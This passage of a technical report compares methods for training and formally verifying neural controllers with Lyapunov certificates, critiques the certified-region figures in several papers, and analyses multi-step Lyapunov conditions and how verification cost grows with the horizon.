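The methods so far require V to fall across the whole box, which can be impossible if the box contains states from which the motor is too weak to recover. When Yang and colleagues trained with this condition on a six-variable model of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, they could always find counterexamples by gradient search.

Their alternative, which the previous section described from the verifier's side, accepts a state x in the box B if V(x) ≥ ρ, or if V falls by the required fraction and the next state stays in B. To train with it, they turn it into a loss. Let R(x) be the amount by which V(g(x)) exceeds (1 − κ)V(x), or zero if it doesn't, and let H(x) measure how far g(x) lands outside B. The loss at x is

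max(0, min(R(x) + c₀H(x), ρ − V(x))),

where c₀ is a positive weight. A state outside the sublevel set has ρ − V(x) ≤ 0, so it contributes nothing.

For a state inside the region, the minimum selects the smaller of two repairs. In the scalar example with c = 1, V(x) = x², B = [−0.8, 0.8] and κ = 0, V is 0.5625 at x = 0.75 and rises by about 0.073 over the next step. If ρ = 0.6, then ρ − V(x) is 0.0375, which is less than the rise, so the gradient raises V at this state and pushes the state out of the region. If ρ = 0.64, the difference is 0.0775, which is more than the rise, so the gradient instead pushes V to decrease over the next step.

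An empty region would satisfy this loss, so Yang and colleagues also choose candidate states that the region should include and add a penalty of max(0, V(x)/ρ − 1) for each one still outside. At first the candidates lie on one level set of the LQR controller's Lyapunov function, because scattered candidates can pull the region in conflicting directions. Later candidates lie just outside the current region. The program also sets ρ above the smallest value of V on the surface of the box, so the region can run along the surface instead of touching it at a single point.

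Training uses only gradient search, and α,β-CROWN runs afterwards. The cleanest evidence for the new condition comes from applying it to networks that Wu and colleagues had already trained. With the controller and V unchanged, the certified region was larger than with the original method for both the pendulum and path tracking.

### Training on the verifier's bounds

A controller can have no counterexamples and still be hard to verify. In the nine-box example of the previous section, V decreases everywhere on [0.2, 0.6], but the first interval bound was too loose to prove it. Training on counterexamples doesn't help there because the interval contains none, so the verifier has to keep splitting it.

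In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) use Yang and colleagues' condition but train on small boxes that together cover B instead of on sampled states. Their method, CT-BaB, uses linear bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the violation in each box. Every step of this computation is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the networks to push the bound below zero.

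A single box the size of B would give useless bounds, so CT-BaB starts from a grid of tens of thousands of smaller boxes. After each pass through the data, it halves every box it still can't verify, choosing the side whose split reduces the loss most. For the six-variable quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to about 29 million. At the end, 95.6% of them needed no further splitting. α,β-CROWN can then start from these boxes instead of B.

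To keep the region large, the program draws random states from the box B and adds a penalty whenever too few of them have V below ρ. The target was 60% to 90% of the box for the two-variable systems and 10% for most of the others.

The table gives the certified volumes that Shi and colleagues report for one trained model per system, with box volumes calculated from the ranges they list. The largest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum is mgl, so a limit of 1.02 mgl is just enough to hold it horizontal. In the last row, the controller has to estimate the state from lidar readings, so the four estimation errors count as extra state variables.

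| System (state variables) | Input limit | Box volume | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque (2) | 8.15 mgl | 576 | 239.04 | 505.4 | 2.1 |
| Pendulum, small torque (2) | 1.02 mgl | 576 | 187.20 | 457.9 | 2.4 |
| Path tracking, large limit (2) | 0.84 | 36 | 18.27 | 20.79 | 1.1 |
| Path tracking, small limit (2) | 0.5 | 36 | 10.53 | 14.03 | 1.3 |
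| Cart with a pole (4) | 30 | 16 | – | 1.35 | – |
| Vertical take-off drone (6) | mg | 5,429 | – | 46.95 | – |
| Quadrotor (6) | 1.25 mg | 5,429 | 3.29 | 54.39 | 16.5 |
| Quadrotor with lidar (8) | 1.5 mg | 0.0010 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 164 |

The comparison is close to fair. The input limits match, and so do most of the boxes, although Yang and colleagues list half the range of tilt angles for the six-variable quadrotor. That difference can't explain a 16-fold gain, since neither region fills more than about 1% of its box. The comparison is more doubtful for the pendulum whose controller receives only the angle. Shi and colleagues report a volume of 12.23 for their region and 6.26 for that of Yang and colleagues, at a torque limit of mgl/3. But the box that Yang and colleagues list for that limit has a volume of 2.5, so the 6.26 must come from another run, possibly one with a higher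 torque limit.

The pendulum areas are also less impressive than they look. The model treats angles a full turn apart as different states, and the box allows 12 radians either way, nearly four full turns in total. Only 151 of the box's 576 units of area have angles within half a turn of upright. At least 354 of the 505 units that CT-BaB certifies therefore lie outside that range and repeat physical positions within it.

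Training a single model per system also gives little evidence of reliability. Li and colleagues ran both methods with five random seeds, using an earlier version of CT-BaB. The ranking reversed on path tracking with the large limit, where Yang and colleagues' method averaged 24.06 and succeeded in every run, while CT-BaB averaged 15.3 and succeeded in 60% of runs. On the cart with a pole, CT-BaB succeeded in one of five runs. It kept its advantage on the six-variable quadrotor, averaging 44.53 ± 18.38 against 2.33 ± 0.47, with 80% of runs succeeding.

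### Finding the edge of the region with Zubov's theorem

All of these methods need someone to choose the box in advance. A box that is too small limits the certified region, while one that is too large leaves nearly all the training states outside the region of attraction. The two-stage method of Li and colleagues starts with a small box and enlarges it during training. It works in continuous time and relies on a theorem of Vladimir Zubov.

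An ordinary Lyapunov function has no fixed scale, so no particular value of V marks the edge of the region of attraction. Zubov's theorem fixes the scale. Suppose a continuously differentiable function W on a set A satisfies

- W(0) = 0, and 0 < W(x) < 1 for every other x in A;
- W(x) approaches 1 as x approaches the boundary of A or goes to infinity;
- ∇W(x) · f(x, π(x)) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)), for some function Ψ that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere.

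Then A is exactly the region of attraction.

For example, if the closed loop is dx/dt = −x + x³ and W(x) = x², the left side of the last condition is 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), so the condition holds with Ψ(x) = 2x². W reaches 1 at x = ±1, which are the endpoints of the region of attraction, −1 < x < 1.

For a real controller nobody has a formula for W, but simulation can supply its values. One solution is

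W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖φ(t, x)‖^p dt),

where φ(t, x) is the state at time t after starting from x, and a and p are positive constants. If the trajectory settles quickly, the integral is small. If it never settles, the integral is infinite and W is 1. Simulating every trajectory to the end would be slow, so Li and colleagues simulate for a short time T and use the network's own estimate of W at the final state for the rest. They found that even T = 0.01 seconds helped.

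The first stage trains V to behave like W. Gradient search supplies one batch of states inside the estimated region and another with V close to 1, near or beyond the region's edge. Random samples would rarely fall inside the region. For the cart with a pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the final box. From time to time, the program simulates trajectories from inside the region and expands the box to include the farthest points on the trajectories that converge, plus a small margin. In one pendulum run with the large torque limit, the box grew from ±1 radian and ±2 radians per second to ±30 radians and ±120 radians per second.

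The second stage is ordinary training on counterexamples found by gradient search. On the cart-pole system, every run of the full method passed formal verification. Without the second stage, every run converged in simulation but none passed verification. No run converged even in simulation when the first stage was skipped or its sampling was replaced with random states.

### Building structure into V

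Ledesma Martin and Pauli changed the form of V instead of the choice of training states. They compared networks that make V positive by construction, which leaves only the decrease condition to verify. This property isn't new in itself. Yang and colleagues already guaranteed it by adding a term that grows with distance from the equilibrium. One of the newer designs, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network (PLNet), also limits how fast V can grow:

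(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖²,

for constants μ and ν that the designer chooses.

These limits guarantee a minimum size for the certified region. Suppose V falls throughout the box with half-width d. Outside the box, V is at least μ²d²/2, so any smaller ρ gives a valid region. Every state closer to the origin than (μ/ν)d has V below μ²d²/2, so the region can include any disc around the origin with radius less than (μ/ν)d. With d = 12, μ = 0.5 and ν = 2, this bound on the radius is 3. Lowering ν to 1 doubles it to 6. In a one-seed test on the pendulum, lowering ν from 16 to 1 raised the certified area from 64 to 262. If the limits are too tight, however, V may not be flexible enough to satisfy the decrease condition.

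They also enlarged the region after training. Once the verifier has proved the decrease condition on the training box, it checks a square ring around the box, then the next ring, and stops at the first failure. The program then computes a new sublevel set for the larger box. The controller and V stay the same. The table shows the average certified area over five seeds, before and after this step.

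| Form of V | Pendulum, before | Pendulum, after | Path tracking, before | Path tracking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 40.1 | 193.9 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Plain network, made positive | 24.5 | 112.5 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Convex network with squared term | 33.6 | 211.5 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Convex network with absolute-value term | 50.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| PLNet | 132.3 | 820.7 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
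| Quadratic | 60.5 | 323.8 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

This comparison is the most even in this section because every row has the same controller architecture, box, input limit and seeds, and failed runs count as zero. Only one run failed, a pendulum run of the convex network with the squared term. PLNet is clearly best on the pendulum, but on path tracking the plain quadratic function overtakes it once the rings are added. The quadratic function's decrease condition held out to an average half-width of 6.4, compared with 4.0 for PLNet.

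Comparisons with the other papers are rougher. PLNet's initial 132 on the pendulum is far below CT-BaB's 505, although both use the same box and torque limit. But Ledesma Martin and Pauli accept only sublevel sets that fit entirely inside the box, while CT-BaB also accepts regions that the box cuts off. For path tracking, the two papers also use different equations of motion.

### What lies behind gains of 5 to 150,000 times?

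Li and colleagues report that their two-stage method gives regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those from earlier methods. The next table shows their averages over five seeds, with success rates in brackets. The two-stage method succeeded in every run. The last column uses the averages to compare the two-stage method with the best earlier method.

| System | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | Two-stage | Gain |
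|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | – | 1.36 (80%) | 20.2 (80%) | 57.6 | 2.9 |
| Double integrator | – | 18.18 (60%) | 130.3 (60%) | 302.5 | 2.3 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 61 (100%) | 70.6 (100%) | 487.5 (80%) | 2,946.5 | 6.0 |
| Pendulum, small torque | – | 217.34 (60%) | 306.3 (40%) | 1,169.2 | 3.8 |
| Path tracking, large limit | 9 (100%) | 24.06 (100%) | 15.3 (60%) | 122.0 | 5.1 |
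| Path tracking, small limit | – | 14.86 (100%) | 12.5 (100%) | 73.8 | 5.0 |
| Cart with a pole | 0.021 (100%) | – | 0.9266 (20%) | 306.1 | 330 |
| Vertical take-off drone | – | – | 49.87 (80%) | 19,100 (not verified) | 383 |
| Quadrotor | – | 2.33 (100%) | 44.53 (80%) | 6,640,000 (not verified) | 149,000 |

The lower end of the range should be 2.3 instead of 5. The upper end comes from the quadrotor, where the region is not certified. For the six-variable systems, "success" means only that a gradient search found no counterexample. On the quadrotor, Li and colleagues formally proved that trajectories starting in a smaller sublevel set never leave it, but they did not prove that these trajectories converge to the equilibrium.

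The input limits match those of CT-BaB on the systems the two papers share, so a stronger motor doesn't explain the gains. The boxes, however, differ in size. The quadrotor's final box in one example run is about 780,000 times as large as CT-BaB's. The two-stage region fills roughly 0.16% of its box, while CT-BaB's fills 0.8%. On the large-torque pendulum, the two-stage region is five times as large as CT-BaB's entire box. CT-BaB already certifies 85% of that box, so better training within that box could have enlarged its region by at most 18%.

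In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's experiments, enlarging the box by adding rings multiplied PLNet's average area on the pendulum by 6.2 with no further training, about the same as the two-stage method's sixfold gain there. A larger box is therefore a plausible explanation for most of the two-stage method's gain, but the comparison doesn't prove that it accounts for all of it, because the two experiments use different controllers and forms of V.

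Li and colleagues can reasonably answer that choosing the box is part of the problem, and that their method solves it. The earlier methods might also fail on a larger box. They work in discrete time, with steps of 0.05 seconds for the pendulum. At 120 radians per second, the edge of the two-stage box, the pendulum would turn 6 radians in one step, almost a full circle. But this also means that the methods being compared control different systems, because only a continuous-time controller can correct its input between steps.

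The baseline average of 70.6 for Yang and colleagues' method on the pendulum with the large torque limit also looks wrong. The same method averages 217.34 with the small limit. Any controller that respects the small limit also respects the large one, so raising the limit can't shrink the best achievable region. Shi and colleagues report 239.04 for the same method with the large limit. The apparent error doesn't affect the gain of 6.0, because CT-BaB is the best earlier method on that system.

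The largest formally proven gain is 330-fold, on the cart with a pole. The baseline is a single successful run of CT-BaB, with a volume of 0.9266. Against the volume of 1.35 that Shi and colleagues themselves report, the gain is about 227-fold. The size of the box also matters, since the two-stage region is 19 times as large as CT-BaB's whole box. But CT-BaB's region filled only 6% to 8% of that box, so it could have grown much further within it.

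## What changes when the proof looks several steps ahead?

The discrete-time methods in the previous section all require V to fall at every step. Some good controllers fail this test for every simple V. If a pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, the controller has to swing it back and forth first, and a simple V usually rises during part of the swing. Long and colleagues therefore require V to fall only on average over the next M steps. More functions can then serve as certificates, but trajectories can leave the certified region for a while before they converge.

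### The multi-step condition

Let x_{k+1}, …, x_{k+M} be the next M states of the closed loop after x_k. The multi-step condition is

(1/M)[σ_1 V(x_{k+1}) + … + σ_M V(x_{k+M})] ≤ (1 − ᾱ)V(x_k),

where ᾱ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, like κ in the one-step condition. The step weights σ_1 to σ_M are non-negative and average at least 1. Without that last requirement the condition would prove nothing. With M = 2 and both weights equal to 0.5, for example, a state that never moved would satisfy it for any ᾱ up to 0.5.

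Setting M = 1 and σ_1 = 1 gives back the one-step condition. One-step certificates also stay valid for larger M, provided the weights average exactly 1. If V falls by the fraction ᾱ at every step, all M future values are at most (1 − ᾱ)V(x_k), and so is their weighted average.

A plant with two state variables and a linear controller shows what the new condition adds. Let the next state be (2x₂, u), with u = 0.2x₁ and V(x) = x₁² + x₂². The weights are σ_1 = 0.4 and σ_2 = 1.6, the values Long and colleagues use in some of their experiments. The table covers the trajectory that starts at (0, 1).

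| Step | State | V | Weighted average of the next two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.928 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.544 |
| 2 | (0, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.148 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0) | 0.64 | 0.087 |

V quadruples in the first step, so the one-step condition fails. But the second step brings V down to 0.16, and the weighted average is (0.4 × 4 + 1.6 × 0.16)/2 = 0.928, which is below the starting value of 1. From a general state, the average is 0.136x₁² + 0.928x₂², which is at most 0.928V(x), so the two-step condition holds everywhere with ᾱ = 0.072.

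### Why the sublevel set is still inside the region of attraction

Let S be the set of states in the box B with V(x) ≤ ρ. Suppose S is closed and bounded, the multi-step condition holds at every state in S, and the M states after any state in S are all in B. The closed loop g is continuous, as before.

The first step of the proof is to show that at least one of the next M states has V at most (1 − ᾱ)V(x_k). If all M values were larger than this, their weighted average would be too, because the weights average at least 1. That would contradict the condition.

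A trajectory that starts in S therefore returns to S within M steps, with a lower V. The condition also holds at the state where it returns, so the argument applies again. After j such returns, V is at most (1 − ᾱ)^j times its starting value. V at the return states tends to zero, and because V is zero only at the equilibrium, these states converge to it.

The states between returns also converge to the equilibrium, because each is at most M − 1 steps after a return state, and g is continuous and maps the equilibrium to itself. So the whole trajectory converges, and S lies inside the region of attraction.

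The same reasoning shows that the equilibrium is stable. A trajectory that starts very close to it has a small V at every return, so the return states stay close, and the state can't move far in the few steps between returns. Long and colleagues prove stability slightly differently, and one of their proofs wrongly assumes that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks from one return to the next. V is guaranteed to shrink, but for a general V the distance can grow. Using the values of V, as above, repairs the proof.

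For the same ᾱ, guaranteed convergence is slower when M is larger, because up to M steps may pass between returns. With ᾱ = 0.02, V can take up to 114 returns to fall by a factor of ten, which is 114 steps if M = 1 and up to 2,280 if M = 20.

### Trajectories can leave the certified region

S is forward invariant when M = 1, but need not be when M is larger. In the two-state example with ρ = 1, S is the disc of radius 1. The trajectory from (0, 1) moves to (2, 0), twice as far from the equilibrium as the boundary of S, and returns to S on the next step.

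A trajectory can therefore converge and still be unsafe. If there is a wall at x₁ = 1.5, the machine hits it on the way to its resting state. Trajectories that start in S stay within a larger set, which consists of S and every state they can reach in the next M − 1 steps. In the example, this adds a thin ellipse that extends to x₁ = ±2.

The weights limit how far V can rise. Every term in the weighted average is non-negative, so no single term can exceed the right-hand side, and

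V(x_{k+i}) ≤ M(1 − ᾱ)V(x_k)/σ_i

whenever σ_i is positive. For the first step of the example, this gives 2 × 0.928/0.4 = 4.64 times the current value, while the true maximum is 4. A weight of zero gives no limit at all for that step.

The verifier must also check that the intermediate states stay in B. No one knows in advance which of the M future states will be the return state, so Long and colleagues extend Yang and colleagues' check on the next state to all M of them. The check also keeps the trajectory where the model of the plant is supposed to hold.

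This requirement can make the region smaller. Suppose B is the square [−1.5, 1.5]² in the two-state example. The disc of radius 1 fits inside B, but the state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0), which is outside. To keep the next state in B, every state in S must satisfy |x₂| ≤ 0.75. The largest disc that meets this condition has radius 0.75 and area 1.77, compared with 3.14 for the original disc.

### The same proof with an ordinary Lyapunov function

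If the weights are constant, a multi-step certificate can always be turned into a one-step certificate. The new Lyapunov function is a weighted sum of V at the current state and the next M − 1 states:

W(x_k) = w_0 V(x_k) + w_1 V(x_{k+1}) + … + w_{M−1} V(x_{k+M−1}),

where w_i = (σ_{i+1} + … + σ_M)/M.

The first coefficient, w_0, is the average of all the weights, so it is at least 1. Each later coefficient is smaller than the one before by σ_i/M. When the system moves forward one step, every value of V in the sum moves one place along. Subtracting W(x_k) from W(x_{k+1}) leaves

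W(x_{k+1}) − W(x_k) = (1/M)[σ_1 V(x_{k+1}) + … + σ_M V(x_{k+M})] − w_0 V(x_k).

The first part is at most (1 − ᾱ)V(x_k) by the multi-step condition. Since w_0 ≥ 1, the difference is at most −ᾱV(x_k). W therefore falls at every step that starts in S, except at the equilibrium.

In the two-state example, w_0 = 1 and w_1 = 0.8, so W(x_k) = V(x_k) + 0.8V(x_{k+1}). Along the trajectory in the table, V takes the values 1, 4, 0.16, 0.64, while W takes the values 4.2, 4.128, 0.672, 0.660. In terms of the state, W is 1.032x₁² + 4.2x₂². The coefficient on x₂² is about four times the one on x₁² because the plant doubles x₂ at the next step.

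W also gives a forward invariant set, the states in B with W(x) ≤ ρ. These states all belong to S because W is never smaller than V. From each of them, W decreases and the next state is in B, so no trajectory leaves the set. With ρ = 1 in the example, the set is an ellipse with an area of 1.51, about 48% of the area of S. A user who needs the machine to stay inside the certified region can use this smaller set.

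However, W can sometimes certify a larger region than V. In the example, W decreases everywhere, so its level isn't limited to the ρ chosen for V. On the square [−1.5, 1.5]², the largest sublevel set of W that fits has an area of 3.50, about twice the 1.77 that the multi-step test certifies with V. The longer horizon is useful here because it reveals a better Lyapunov function.

#### An earlier construction and a faulty one

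Ahmadi and Parrilo (2008), in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov Functions for Stability of Discrete Time Nonlinear and Switched Systems*, had already derived a more general version of W. They allow a different function for each step, V¹ for one step ahead, V² for two, and so on, and require the sum of the changes to be negative:

[V¹(x_{k+1}) − V¹(x_k)] + … + [V^M(x_{k+M}) − V^M(x_k)] < 0.

Choosing Vⁱ = σ_i V/M gives the W above, and intermediate weights may be zero. The paper concludes that these relaxed functions are equivalent to ordinary Lyapunov functions with a specific structure.

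Long and colleagues propose another sum in an appendix, V(x_k) + βV(x_{k+1}) + … + β^{M−1}V(x_{k+M−1}), but it does not always fall from one step to the next. Their rule for choosing β allows any value below 0.2 in the two-state example. With β = 0.1, the sum rises from 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 to 4 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 4.016. From this starting state, the sum falls only if β is above about 0.78, so no allowed value works. The proof mistakenly omits a term, (1/β − 1) times the part of the sum after V(x_k), which is never negative and equals 3.6 here.

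They also describe an explicit formula for the zero-weight case as an open problem. For constant weights, Ahmadi and Parrilo's construction already gives one. If the weights change from state to state, the coefficients change too and the terms no longer cancel, so this W can't be used. The argument about returning to S still works, because it uses the condition at one state at a time.

#### When a simple V is enough

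The advantage of a longer horizon is that V can be simpler than W. Ahmadi and Parrilo illustrate this with a system that has one state variable and multiplies it by a factor that depends on its size:

- 0.5 if |x| is below 6;
- 1.5 if |x| is from 6 up to 7;
- 0.75 if |x| is from 7 up to 9;
- 0.4 if |x| is 9 or more.

From 8, the state goes to 6, 9, 3.6 and then 1.8. No quadratic V falls at every step or over every two steps, because the state moves farther from zero when it goes from 6 to 9 in one step and from 8 to 9 in two. But V(x) = |x| satisfies the averaged condition with weights of 0.8 and 1.2. At 8, the weighted average of the next two values is 7.8, and at 6 it is 5.76.

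The search for this certificate has two unknowns, the slope of V and the balance between the two steps. An ordinary Lyapunov function made of four quadratic pieces has ten unknowns. A polynomial of degree four also works and has only three, but its number of coefficients grows quickly with the state dimension.

The dynamics make W more complex than V. If g is a polynomial of degree d and V has degree q, V(g(x)) generally has degree dq. In the scalar example from the earlier sections, with g(x) = 0.5x + x³ and V(x) = x², the two-step W has degree 6. If g contains a neural network, so does W, even if V is quadratic.

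A flexible enough V could learn the shape of W directly. The verifier would then need only one copy of g, whereas checking that W decreases takes as many steps of the dynamics as checking the multi-step condition. Only experiments can show whether training finds such a V. A longer horizon also can't enlarge the region of attraction of a fixed controller. In the scalar example, V(x) = x² with M = 1 already certifies every interval inside the true region, so using more steps wouldn't certify a larger one.

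### The linear example and its discount factor

Long and colleagues came to the multi-step condition through reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to minimise a total cost. The total usually includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a cost j steps in the future is multiplied by γ^j. Training often also produces a value function J(x), which estimates the total discounted cost from state x.

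J is a natural candidate for V, since it is usually small near the target and large far from it. But discounting can stop it from falling. If ℓ_k is the cost at step k, then J(x_k) = ℓ_k + γJ(x_{k+1}), so

J(x_{k+1}) = [J(x_k) − ℓ_k]/γ.

Subtracting the cost lowers J, but dividing by γ raises it again. If γ is too small, the controller may not be stable, because costs in the distant future are given little weight.

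Long and colleagues test this on a simple plant, x_{k+1} = 2x_k + u_k, with a cost of x² + u² per step. The optimal controller for a given γ is linear, and it stabilises the plant exactly when γ is above 1/3. They then add a quadratic term to J and look for values of γ at which a set of matrix inequalities proves that the sum is a valid certificate. The one-step inequalities, from earlier work by Postoyan and colleagues, prove this only for γ > 0.8090. With M = 2 and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, Long and colleagues report a threshold of 0.6229, and they find that a larger M brings it closer to 1/3.

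The gap between 1/3 and 0.8090 comes from slack in the matrix inequalities, not from a weakness of one-step Lyapunov functions. The closed loop multiplies x by a constant whose magnitude is less than 1 whenever γ > 1/3, so V(x) = x² falls at every step for every stabilising γ. J is a multiple of x² here, so it also works without any added term.

The figure of 0.6229 is also doubtful, because one of the matrix inequalities for M = 2 has a minus sign where the proof needs a plus. As printed, the inequalities with weights of 0.6 and 1.4 would certify every γ above about 0.243. But at γ = 0.3 the closed loop is unstable, since the optimal controller multiplies the state by about 1.08 at each step.

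### From predictive control to neural controllers

The idea of letting V rise for a while is much older than neural controllers. Ahmadi and Parrilo trace it to continuous-time work by Butz, who put a condition on the first three derivatives of V, and Yorke, who used the second derivative. Aeyels and Peuteman later allowed occasional increases in V. In discrete time, their condition amounts to requiring V to fall over every block of m steps.

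The weighted average that Long and colleagues use comes from the flexible-step predictive control of Fürnsinn and colleagues. In that method, the controller plans a sequence of inputs under the constraint that V decreases on average over the next m steps, so V must be lower than its current value at some step in the plan. The controller applies the planned inputs up to such a step, then makes a new plan.

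In an illustration with m = 4, the controller applies two inputs from its first plan, one from the second and four from the third. V is higher at the end of the first plan than at the start, so the plan would have failed a test that compared only those two values. Fürnsinn and colleagues apply the method to nonholonomic systems, such as vehicles that can't move sideways, for which standard one-step predictive control may fail to converge. *Flexible-step MPC for Switched Linear Systems with No Quadratic Common Lyapunov Function* (2024) extends it to systems that switch between several linear rules.

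Fürnsinn and colleagues prove convergence for any non-negative weights that average at least 1, but stability only when all the weights are positive. A zero weight puts no limit on V at that step, and their controller can choose its inputs freely within the constraints. The closed loops in this report have a fixed, continuous g, which limits how far a small state can move in a few steps, so stability holds even with zero weights.

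A fixed neural controller computes a new input at every step and has no multi-step plan to interrupt. Only the proof uses the requirement that V return to a lower value, so the multi-step condition can certify an existing controller without changing how it runs.

Long and colleagues test this on two controllers from reinforcement learning. One swings up a pendulum with a torque limit one fifth of the largest gravitational torque, and the other swings up a pole on a cart. The tests use M = 15 for the pendulum and M = 20 for the cart and pole. V combines the value function with a trained correction, and a second network chooses the weights for each state. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart and pole. Because these states were sampled, the result is strong evidence but not a proof. The tests also exclude a small ball around the equilibrium,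 because such controllers often settle near the target instead of exactly on it.

During training, *MSACL* (2025) collects short sequences of states and labels each later state by whether it satisfies an exponential decay condition. The Lyapunov network then learns from these labels.

For formal verification, Long and colleagues fix the weights and use at most M = 3, because verifying a network of weights together with the controller and V is too demanding for existing tools. They choose the weights by grid search. For the pendulum with M = 3, the weights are 0.3, 1.5 and 1.2, which give W(x_k) = V(x_k) + 0.9V(x_{k+1}) + 0.4V(x_{k+2}). The certified regions are larger than with M = 1, and verification takes longer.

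The formally verified pendulum is a different problem from the swing-up task. Its motor is strong enough to lift it directly. Its time step is 0.05 seconds, so three steps cover only 0.15 seconds, about a tenth of the time a freely hanging pendulum of that length takes for one small swing. Since the proof doesn't cover a whole swing, the larger regions more likely come from the extra flexibility of W or a change in what training finds.

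### How large does M have to be?

With a long enough horizon, even the distance to the equilibrium can serve as V. Geiselhart, Gielen and colleagues (2013), in *An Alternative Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Discrete–Time Systems*, study functions that are lower after exactly M steps, with no condition on the steps in between. This is the multi-step condition with all the weight on the last step. Suppose the closed loop is exponentially stable, meaning that there are constants C ≥ 1 and μ < 1 such that

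‖x_k‖ ≤ Cμ^k‖x_0‖

for every starting state. Then ‖x_M‖ is smaller than ‖x_0‖ as soon as Cμ^M < 1. Any M above log C / log(1/μ) is therefore enough, and V can be any norm, or a suitable increasing function of one such as its square.

In the two-state example, C = √10 and μ = √0.4 satisfy the bound, and the formula gives M = 3. But M = 2 is enough, because two steps multiply every state by exactly 0.4. The formula gives a horizon that is guaranteed to work, but not necessarily the shortest one.

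The difference can be much larger. For one linear system with two state variables, Geiselhart and colleagues obtain M = 74 by estimating C and μ from matrix inequalities. Checking directly how much k steps can stretch a state gives M = 11. For a system with ten state variables, the values are 39 and 17 when distance is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. If distance is the largest absolute value instead, the direct check gives 20.

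Averaging can shorten the horizon further. In Ahmadi and Parrilo's example with one state variable, |x| can be larger after two steps than at the start, but after three steps it is at most 0.45 times its starting value. A condition on the last step alone therefore needs M = 3, while the averaged condition needs only M = 2.

A V that fits the dynamics well can work with M = 1, while a generic one may need M = 10 or 20. Looking 11 steps ahead in a linear system only requires multiplying matrices, but with a neural controller the verifier has to bound 11 copies of the network in sequence. Training a better V and keeping M small is therefore usually more practical.

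The theorem's guarantee is also weaker when the system is asymptotically but not exponentially stable. In that case, Geiselhart and colleagues show that, for any two distances 0 < a < b, some M works for all states whose distance from the equilibrium is between a and b, but M may have to grow as a approaches zero or b increases. Their results assume that every starting state converges, whereas a neural controller usually has a limited region of attraction. *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (2016) is closer to that situation because it gives a similar theorem, in continuous time, for stability on an invariant subset of the state space.

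None of this gives a general way to choose M before the stability of the closed loop is known. *Converse Lyapunov theorems for discrete-time linear switching systems with regular switching sequences* (Jungers, Philippe and colleagues, 2016) covers linear systems that switch between several rules. It gives conditions on the long-run growth rate under which one can compute a sufficient number of steps, but the growth rate already determines whether the system is stable. For general nonlinear systems, Geiselhart and colleagues warn that finding a suitable M may be computationally intractable or undecidable. Long and colleagues fix M before training and leave open how to find the smallest value that works.

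## How do verification time and certified volume change as the horizon grows?

With a longer certificate horizon, a simpler V can pass the test, but the verifier has to work through more of the trajectory. A rough model of its running time is

time ≈ number of boxes × cost per box.

The time per box always rises with M, but the number of boxes can rise or fall, so a two-step proof is sometimes quicker than a one-step proof of the same region. A graphics processor handles the boxes in batches, and a small problem may fit into a single batch, where extra boxes add almost no time. Starting the program also takes a few seconds regardless of M. The model is therefore most useful for problems that take the processor minutes or hours.

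### What one box costs

At horizon M, the computation graph contains M chained copies of the closed loop g, because x_{k+2} = g(g(x_k)). V appears M + 1 times, once at the current state and once at each future state. A backward pass handles each operation once, so one pass at M = 3 takes at most about three times as much computation as one pass at M = 1.

But the pass also needs a range for the input of every ReLU and every curved operation. The simplest and tightest way to get these ranges, according to Li and colleagues, is a separate backward pass for each one. Operations in the later copies of g have further to go. Suppose g consists of p layers that all cost the same. Bounding layer number i takes i units of work, so bounding all of them takes

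1 + 2 + … + pM = pM(pM + 1)/2 units.

With p = 4, this gives 10 units at M = 1, 36 at M = 2 and 78 at M = 3. At M = 20 it gives 3,240, which is 324 times the one-step figure. As p increases, the ratio to the one-step figure approaches M².

A program can avoid most of this work by computing ranges once for a large box and reusing them after each split, since ranges that hold on a box also hold on every part of it. In α,β-CROWN, for example, the first pass over the whole box can supply starting ranges for the branch-and-bound stage. The time per box then grows roughly linearly in M again. But ranges from a large box are too wide for a small one, which loosens the final bound and leads to more splitting. Interval arithmetic is also fast and has the same drawback.

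The number of inequalities also grows with the horizon M. The multi-step test requires all M future states to stay in the box B, and each of the n state variables has an upper and a lower limit. With the decrease condition, that makes 1 + 2nM inequalities, each of which must hold unless V(x) ≥ ρ. Going from M = 1 to M = 3 raises the count from 5 to 13 for a pendulum with two state variables, and from 13 to 37 for a six-variable quadrotor. When several conditions must all hold, α,β-CROWN adds each one separately to its list of open problems. The limits on future states are often easy to prove because the trajectory stays well inside B, but they become hard when the certified region reaches the edge of B.

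### Mixed-integer programs

The exact encoding of ReLUs suffers more from a longer horizon. Let the controller have n_π neurons and V have n_V. If none of them has a fixed sign, the program needs

M·n_π + (M + 1)·n_V

binary variables. The count grows by the same amount with each step, but the number of on/off combinations is 2 to the power of that count, so each step multiplies it by 2 to the power n_π + n_V.

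The pendulum networks in the experiment below have up to 32 neurons in the controller and 40 in V. In the worst case, that gives 112 binary variables at M = 1, 184 at M = 2 and 256 at M = 3. If V is quadratic, only the controller's neurons add binary variables.

With M = 1, x_k is the only state that enters the plant, so the cell-by-cell method of Wu and colleagues can take one cell of the state space at a time. With M = 2, x_{k+1} also enters the plant and can be in any of several cells. The program then needs either more binary variables to select the cell or one looser enclosure that covers them all. If the state can reach ten cells at each step, every starting cell has 10 possible routes at M = 2 and 100 at M = 3.

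### Why the number of boxes can fall

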